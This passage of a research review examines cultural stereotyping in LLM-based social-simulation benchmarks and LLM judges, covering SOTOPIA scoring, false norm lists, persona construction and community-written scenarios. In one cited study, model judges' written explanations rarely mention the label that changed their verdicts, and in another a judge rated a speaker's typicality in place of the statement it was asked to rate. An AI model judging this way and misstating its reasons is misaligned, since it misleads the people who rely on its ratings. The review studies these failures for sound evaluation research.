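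SOTOPIA's social-rules score can lead to the same mistake, because it runs from −10 to 0 and GPT-4 gave nearly everyone a score close to 0. Suppose raters in country A give a blunt remark 0 and raters in country B give it −3. A judge that gives 0 to almost everything will match country A's raters even if it has learned nothing about that country's manners. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. When Zhou and colleagues validated SOTOPIA, they averaged the raters' scores into one human score, so their results can't reveal this problem.

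### A judge with the wrong norm

Many designers give the judge a list of norms so that its ratings don't have to depend on what the model learned about a country in training. This helps only if the list is right or the judge detects the errors in it. *The Culture Within* suggests that models often don't use what they have learned when a prompt contradicts it, although the study tested models on giving advice, not on judging.

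In one of the 9,261 scenarios, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the Cultural Atlas, the host should open it later. Given only the country and two options, the three models chose the documented behaviour in 76–87% of such scenarios. Adding a sentence that stated the opposite custom, in this case that people open gifts immediately, lowered the share to 29–44%, which is worse than guessing.

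The models retained information about the country. When the researchers blocked the false sentence in two of the models from influencing the rest of the calculation, the share of correct answers rose from 26% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 18% to 86% in Gemma 3 12B. These figures cover only cases that the model had answered correctly when given the country alone.

How the prompt presented the norm mattered more than whether the norm was true. When the false norm came from "a guide to local customs", the models gave the documented advice only 5–8% of the time. When the user expressed doubt about it, the figure rose to 43–91%. Naming the country also made two models more likely to accept the false norm, perhaps because the norm then looked like information about a real place.

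A norm list is much more like the guide than like the doubtful user. For example, the judge in *LiveCultureBench* receives its norms without the agreement levels that would show which ones the original commenters disputed. Larger models may resist false norms better than these three, which have 8 to 27 billion parameters. But a designer who supplies a list usually wants the judge to follow it, so a judge that follows instructions more closely could be worse at catching errors in the list.

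### Compression in judges, caricature in characters

A model that understates the differences between countries in a survey may still write caricatures, because the two tasks use what it has learned about a country differently. To predict a survey average, it has to estimate how much the country differs from others, but to write a character who is recognisably from that country, it only has to pick something that sets the country apart, however slightly.

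Suppose a model believes that 30% of people in country A speak bluntly to colleagues, compared with 25% in country B. Its estimates of how acceptable bluntness is in the two countries will be close. If a designer then asks for 100 characters who are typical of A, the model might make 80 of them blunt, because bluntness is one of the few traits it associates more with A than with B. The share of blunt characters would then be 55 percentage points higher than the model's estimate for country B, even though the model believes the two countries differ by only five points.

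The weak correlations in the survey comparison make this worse. If the model is wrong about which country is blunter, it will repeat the mistake in most of the characters, but the same mistake in a survey estimate would move the average only slightly.

When a judge scores social rules, it assesses whether behaviour is acceptable, which is close to the survey task. When it scores believability, it assesses whether behaviour fits the persona, and a trait that people associate with the country is an easy sign of fit. The same model may therefore apply nearly universal manners in the first score and a national stereotype in the second.

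This would also fit Chae and colleagues' finding that a bare country label exaggerated the differences between simulated countries, while long lists of attributes shrank them. But it remains a hypothesis. A direct test would have one model estimate how common a behaviour is in several countries, write 100 characters for each country, and then judge characters who do or don't show the behaviour.

### One blunt remark, two scores

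Suppose Marta, the German tax adviser, finds an error in a colleague's work. She could tactfully suggest that he check a figure again, or bluntly tell him that it is wrong and he should redo it. The table uses invented scores on SOTOPIA's scales to show how the word "German" could affect the scores for believability and social rules. The last column adds the two scores and divides by seven, the number of dimensions in the overall score.

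| What the judge sees and applies | Remark | Believability | Social rules | Contribution to overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nationality, general manners | Tactful | 8 | 0 | 1.14 |
| No nationality, general manners | Blunt | 8 | −2 | 0.86 |
| "German", general manners | Tactful | 7 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "German", general manners | Blunt | 9 | −2 | 1.00 |
| "German", a norm that Germans are blunt | Tactful | 7 | 0 | 1.00 |
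| "German", a norm that Germans are blunt | Blunt | 9 | 0 | 1.29 |

When no nationality is given, the judge scores the tactful remark 0.29 points higher than the blunt one. When the label "German" is added, the judge rates the blunt remark as more in character and the tactful one as less so, and the advantage disappears. The judge now both rewards and penalizes the same remark, but the overall score doesn't show this because the two effects cancel out. If the judge also applies a norm that Germans are blunt, the blunt remark scores 0.29 points higher. Marta's words and her colleague's reaction are the same in every version.

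The survey comparison suggests that the middle case is the most likely without a norm list, since models' ratings of acceptable behaviour vary only a little from country to country. But a judge as lenient as GPT-4 might deduct only one point, leaving the blunt remark ahead by 0.14 points. A model trained on the overall score would then learn to play Germans as blunt, even though the judge rates bluntness as bad manners.

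If Marta's profile described her as unusually tactful, a good judge would give the tactful remark a high believability score even though she is German. If the profile doesn't mention tact, a score of 7 for the remark reflects the judge's belief about Germans rather than a flaw in how the agent played her.

### Hiding the nationality from the judge

The simplest way to measure this effect would be to show a judge the same conversation twice, once with the nationality in the profile and once without it. No published study appears to have done this with role-played conversations, and the closest experiments used other kinds of text.

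Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political subjects. The models saw each statement without a source and with several invented sources, including "a person from China". Attributing a statement to a Chinese person lowered average agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6 percentage points compared with no source.

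In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It reasoned that a Chinese person would be expected to support the official position that Taiwan is part of China. The model was evaluating whether the speaker was typical instead of evaluating the statement, as the task required. This is an extreme example on an unusually sensitive subject, and the models date from early 2025. Still, a judge that reasoned this way could mark down a Chinese persona for holding an unexpected opinion.

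A judge's written reasons may not reveal such an effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), six older models compared pairs of texts with invented labels. For creative writing, swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" changed how often a judge chose the first text by 9 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model, but at most 5% of the explanations mentioned the date. SOTOPIA's judge also gives a reason for each score, but Marta's nationality could still have affected a score even if the reason never mentions it.

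Removing the label wouldn't make the judge fully blind either. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, gave six models emails by learners of Japanese and native speakers' rewrites of the same emails, without any information about the writers. The models still rated the learners as less fluent, competent and warm, as Japanese raters did. The models' ratings also varied with the learners' first language, which had no significant effect on the Japanese raters' ratings.

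Deleting the word "German" would not be enough to test Marta's case, because her name, an office in Munich or a German phrase could still reveal her nationality to the judge. A researcher could instead write the conversation without such clues and add only the nationality, "German" in one version and "Brazilian" in another. If the judge found the blunt remark more believable only when Marta was labelled German, the label would be the cause.

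## Tests of ways to reduce the stereotyping

When a persona contains little more than a nationality, the model has to make up the other details. One remedy is to take those details from data about a real person. Researchers have also changed who writes the scenarios, how breaches of custom are judged, and how the target agent interprets its partner.

### Personas built from one person's values

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues built each persona from one real respondent's answers to the ten World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. Some of the eight phrases that every Japanese character shared in CLCA came from the same questions. A model wrote a sentence beginning with "You" for each possible answer, and each persona consists of the ten sentences that match its respondent's answers.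 Two Japanese characters are therefore identical only if their respondents answered all ten questions alike.

These sentences can introduce stereotypes of their own. A model told that someone opposes homosexuality may treat the person as conservative about everything. The researchers therefore tried prompting for wording that would block such inferences, and personas without this wording predicted survey answers significantly less well.

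Twelve models then answered 35 other questions from the survey for ten countries. The table shows how far the simulated national averages were from the real ones, as a share of the answer scale.

| What the prompt described | All ten countries | UK | Iceland | Ghana | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical human | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| A typical person from the country | 0.154 | 0.117 | 0.157 | 0.174 | 0.170 |
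| A person with demographic details | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.114 | 0.175 | 0.167 |
| A person with ten values | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.097 | 0.121 | 0.125 |

On a scale from 1 to 10, the average error was about 1.4 points when the prompt gave only a country and 1.0 when it also gave values. For Iceland, naming the country made the answers less accurate than naming no country. Adding values also reduced the bias towards countries that models already represent well. The gap in error between Jordan and the UK fell from 0.053 with only a country label to 0.039 with values. Leaving the country out of the value prompts made only a modest difference.

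The test was fairly favourable to the method, because some test questions resemble the ten used to build the personas. For example, one of the ten is about the importance of God, and a test question is about the importance of religion. The test also can't show whether Tarek would bargain more realistically if he had an Egyptian respondent's values, because the survey measures attitudes.

### Restoring the variety of answers

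Value personas gave more varied answers than country prompts did, but still much less varied ones than people give. A common fix is to raise the "temperature", which makes a model's less likely answers more likely. This also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues corrected for that with a second term:

new probability of answer k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β r_k)

p_k is the model's original probability for answer k, r_k is that answer's number on the scale, and T is the temperature. β is chosen so that the average stays the same.

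For example, a model might assign probabilities of 1%, 9%, 81% and 9% to the answers 1 to 4, so the average answer is 2.98. A temperature of 2 changes these to about 6%, 19%, 56% and 19%, and the average drops to 2.88. The correction then gives 4%, 16%, 57% and 23%, which restores the average to 2.98 but keeps most of the extra variety.

The researchers set the temperature for each question using human answers to the other questions. The calibrated answers matched the variety of human answers much more closely, and the error in the averages stayed the same by design.

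Calibration suits surveys better than benchmarks. It makes each simulated person less predictable, but a benchmark needs people who differ from one another. A seller who is stubborn in one conversation and yielding in the next can't replace two sellers with different temperaments. Calibration also works by adjusting numbered answers, which a conversation doesn't have.

### Inferring a mixture of cultures from the conversation

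In *Don't Box Me In*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed how the target interprets its partner. Their method, DyCAC, starts with a list of countries or regions that the partner might come from, each with its six national Hofstede scores. At every turn, a model rates how plausible each origin is and how natural the partner's words would be for someone from there. The product of the two ratings sets each origin's weight in an average of the Hofstede scores. The program drops low-weight origins and adds new candidates as the conversation goes on. It also estimates the six scores directly from the partner's words and blends these estimates with the average.

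Suppose country A scores 90 for individualism and country B scores 30. If A's ratings are 0.6 and 0.5 and B's are 0.4 and 0.9, the weights are their products, 0.30 and 0.36, and the weighted average is about 57. If the direct estimate is 80 and both count equally, the final score is about 69. DyCAC treats a score above 65 as high, so the target gets an instruction to present its offer in terms of personal choice and individual benefit.

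The next table shows results on SOTOPIA for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last three rows each show results with one part of the method removed.

| Version | Overall | Goal | Knowledge | Relationship | Social rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 3.56 | 7.39 | 5.65 | 3.24 | −0.14 |
| Full method | 3.80 | 7.93 | 6.11 | 3.33 | −0.12 |
| No cultural inference | 3.61 | 7.77 | 5.69 | 2.98 | −0.15 |
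| No extraction of facts and cues | 3.64 | 7.74 | 5.60 | 3.16 | −0.13 |
| No memory | 3.65 | 7.58 | 5.90 | 3.23 | −0.11 |

The full method also scored higher than three training methods, the best of which scored 3.75. With the larger Gemma4-26B, it raised the overall score from 3.67 to 3.82, although the social-rules score fell slightly. Most of the gain for Qwen came from the goals and knowledge scores, and the scores most open to cultural judgement hardly changed.

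Removing cultural inference reduced the 0.24-point gain by 0.19 points. But removing either of the other two parts reduced it by nearly as much, and the three reductions add up to about twice the gain. The parts evidently depend on one another, so the ablation doesn't show that knowledge of cultures alone contributed 0.19 points.

SOTOPIA's characters also have no stated nationality, so there was usually no correct country to infer. In 70.4% of the conversations, the country with the highest weight changed more than twice. A partner's nationality doesn't change during a conversation, so the countries seem to have served as shorthand for ways of talking, such as "American" for someone who stresses their own interests.

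That shorthand still rests on country stereotypes. To rate how natural a remark would be for a Japanese speaker, a model has to rely on learned generalizations about how Japanese people talk. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that Hofstede's national scores don't capture subcultures. The harm is probably smaller than with a fixed label, because the partner's next remark can change the weights.

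Dai and colleagues found that the mixture of countries did better than the highest-weighted country alone. However, the mixture version also included the direct estimate from the partner's words, which could explain the difference. Testing that estimate alone would show whether the national profiles contribute anything.

### Census-based characters that drift

The simulated town drew age, gender and nationality separately, which produced unlikely residents. NVIDIA's Nemotron Personas, a collection of invented people for several countries, address this problem with population statistics. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale* (2026), the Korean version uses a statistical model and a language model to produce people whose traits match real distributions. In the American version, according to NVIDIA's *Data Designer Tutorial*, the language model writes fields such as hobbies,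 career goals and "cultural background". These fields can therefore still contain stereotypes, even if the proportions of farmers and pensioners are right.

*Simulating Multipersona Cultural Interaction*, a 2025 study, had these personas talk to one another. They represented their backgrounds well, but during the conversations they made things up and drifted from their profiles, and they were unstable across languages. Starting with a realistic population therefore does not guarantee realistic conversations.

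In *Persistent Personas?* (2026), Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models follow their personas less closely as a dialogue goes on, especially when they also have a task to complete. Their replies become more like the ones the same model gives without a persona. In a SOTOPIA-style test, where every character has a goal, a carefully described Kenyan character could gradually come to sound like the model with no persona.

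A questionnaire may not detect that a character's traits are fading. *Stable Personas* (2026) tested seven models and found that characters kept describing themselves consistently while observers saw less and less of their strong or moderate traits. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) used training to reduce inconsistency by over 55% in simulated patients, students and chat partners. But a model trained to be consistent would also play a stereotyped profile more faithfully.

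Agents that use data from real group members can still make errors. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) describes an agent that speaks for a group in conversations with outsiders, using information from its members. Members recognised their own views in its replies, but on closer review they found that it sometimes mixed up different people's views or added opinions nobody had expressed.

### Scenarios that community members write or veto

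People from the community can write the material themselves. For *JUBAKU* (2026), a test of stereotypes in Japanese-language models, six native Japanese annotators wrote every dialogue and both possible replies. The researchers made 1,216 test items from these 152 originals. SocialCC has far more handwritten scenarios in total but averages only 51 per country.

For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations about what people ask, then recruited speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write questions for health chatbots. One writer asked whether papaya leaves help against dengue, and another asked how to control diabetes without tablets. Local beliefs matter to the first question but hardly to the second. A set of social scenarios needs the same mixture, because most of an Egyptian's conversations, for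 example, aren't about Egyptian culture.

The writers earned 10 rupees per question, so all 1,590 questions cost about 15,900 rupees, or less than $200. Recruitment, interviews, training and review probably cost far more. Using model judges to save money on the ratings would have changed the results, because their scores correlated at only about 0.13 with the community raters' scores.

The choice of reviewers also matters. Hamna and colleagues cite evidence that people living outside a region are more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotyped depictions of it as representative. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers per country review each item, and a rejection by either on a basic check such as naturalness removes the item.

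Letting any one reviewer veto a scenario makes a missed stereotype less likely. If 40% of a country's people would notice a stereotype in a scenario, a single reviewer from that country would miss it 60% of the time, two would both miss it 36% of the time, and five would all miss it only 8% of the time. But reviewers may also reject accurate scenarios that seem atypical, such as one about a quiet Brazilian who dislikes football. If each reviewer rejects 10% of accurate scenarios, independently of the others, five reviewers would remove 41% of them.

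Reviewers change a lot of the material they check. In *VideoNorms* (2025), annotators correcting draft notes about social norms in television shows edited 18–26% of the fields for American shows and 42–53% for Chinese ones. In *CulturALL* (2026), a set of culture-related tasks, reviewers rejected 16.9% of the samples and revised another 8.1%. These figures cover errors of all kinds and don't measure how the corrections affected models' scores. Researchers could measure that effect for a social benchmark by scoring the same models on its scenarios before and after review.

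### Recording disagreement about a norm

A benchmark can also record who disagreed. *ScopeBench* (2026) publishes all three annotators' votes on whether each of 3,323 norms is specific to a culture or universal, and 97.44% of the votes are unanimous. The published votes contain little of the original disagreement because the annotators were checking an already proposed label, and the team removed any norm on which fewer than two of them agreed with that label.

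*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) accepts a range of replies instead of one right answer. Three people from each of eight countries chose among five replies to a remark, ordered by style, for example from proud to humble. The accepted range is the average choice plus or minus 0.674 standard deviations, rounded to whole replies.

This is fairer than a single answer, but it works badly when raters disagree. If two raters choose reply 1 and the third chooses reply 5, the range runs from 1 to 4, which includes three replies nobody chose and leaves out reply 5. Wide ranges also make guessing easier, so a model could score better for a country because that country's raters disagreed.

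In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in five countries whether someone should follow a local norm or a personal preference. In one scenario set in India, a guest can wait for the host or start eating while the food is hot. Participants agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country, so high agreement among raters may mean that they know a culture only superficially.

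Models often chose the majority's answer but were poor at recognising which questions divided people. The best correlation with human disagreement was 0.24, so a designer can't rely on asking a model how contested a norm is. Telling a model the participant's country and demographic details made its estimates of how people's answers were split more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. One model, Mistral, kept choosing the norm even when both characters preferred to ignore it.

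### Scoring by the share of people who object

A designer with enough raters could deduct points in proportion to how many object. The following example uses invented answers from 20 people in one country about two dinner guests.

| Guest and behaviour | Raters who object | Yes-or-no penalty | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A arrives 20 minutes late | 11 of 20 | 1 | 0.55 |
| A brings no gift | 11 of 20 | 1 | 0.55 |
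| **Total for A** | | **2** | **1.10** |
| B keeps her shoes on | 19 of 20 | 1 | 0.95 |
| B declines a second helping | 9 of 20 | 0 | 0.45 |
| **Total for B** | | **1** | **1.40** |

Guest A does worse under the yes-or-no rule, which penalises whatever a majority objects to, but guest B does worse under graded scoring. The graded total is also easier to interpret, because it is the number of objections to expect from a host picked at random from the raters. If two raters changed their minds about lateness, A's yes-or-no total would fall from 2 to 1, while its graded total would fall only from 1.10 to 1.00.

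The share measures disagreement among people, whereas conformal sampling measures a judge's uncertainty about its verdict. The share treats mild irritation and deep offence alike, so raters should also say how serious the breach is. It is only a starting point for a particular host, whose own reaction should count for more.

### Cost, small groups and the default

Graded scoring needs many raters. If 20 people split 11 to 9, the standard error of the share is about 0.11, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. With three raters, the standard error is about 0.29. Collecting 20 opinions on each of the town's 23,798 norms would take about 476,000 judgements. It would take fewer judgements to collect opinions only on behaviour that occurs in the conversations and affects the models' ranking.

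Designers who lack the resources for this could instead ask community members to check the scoring criteria. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) suggests such a check for model-written criteria, followed by closer work with the community if its members see things very differently.

Small groups are harder to cover. A group that makes up 5% of a country would have one member among 20 typical raters, and the other 19 could outvote that member on the group's own customs. Separate scores for each group, as in *Jury Duty*, would prevent this but require more people. *Toward Cultural Alignment* recruited 19 people for five African communities, about four each, and still needed 15 focus-group sessions.

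Tan and colleagues gave small groups more weight in CultureConverse by sampling 58 subgroup identities equally, instead of using only ten regional labels. This improves coverage, but a persona with a finer label can still be stereotyped. The program also selects taboos by region and subject rather than by subgroup, so the taboos for two groups in Malaysia may come from the same list.

Removing culture altogether would avoid these drawbacks, but the model would then use its default. When Abels and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B to answer as a "typical human", its answers fell among those of Catholic European countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

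Another option is to put the norm in the conversation, as Liu and colleagues did with reversed norms and partners of unknown culture. In *LoSoNA* (2026), the other members of a group chat demonstrate a local norm without stating it, and the model being tested has to notice it before replying. The developers also ran the scenarios without the demonstrations and kept those in which models tended to break the norm, so a model can't pass by relying on its default manners. The set has only 38 scenarios, all selected by the developers. It tests whether a model can learn a norm from the conversation, but not whether it already knows a custom that a guest should know before arriving.
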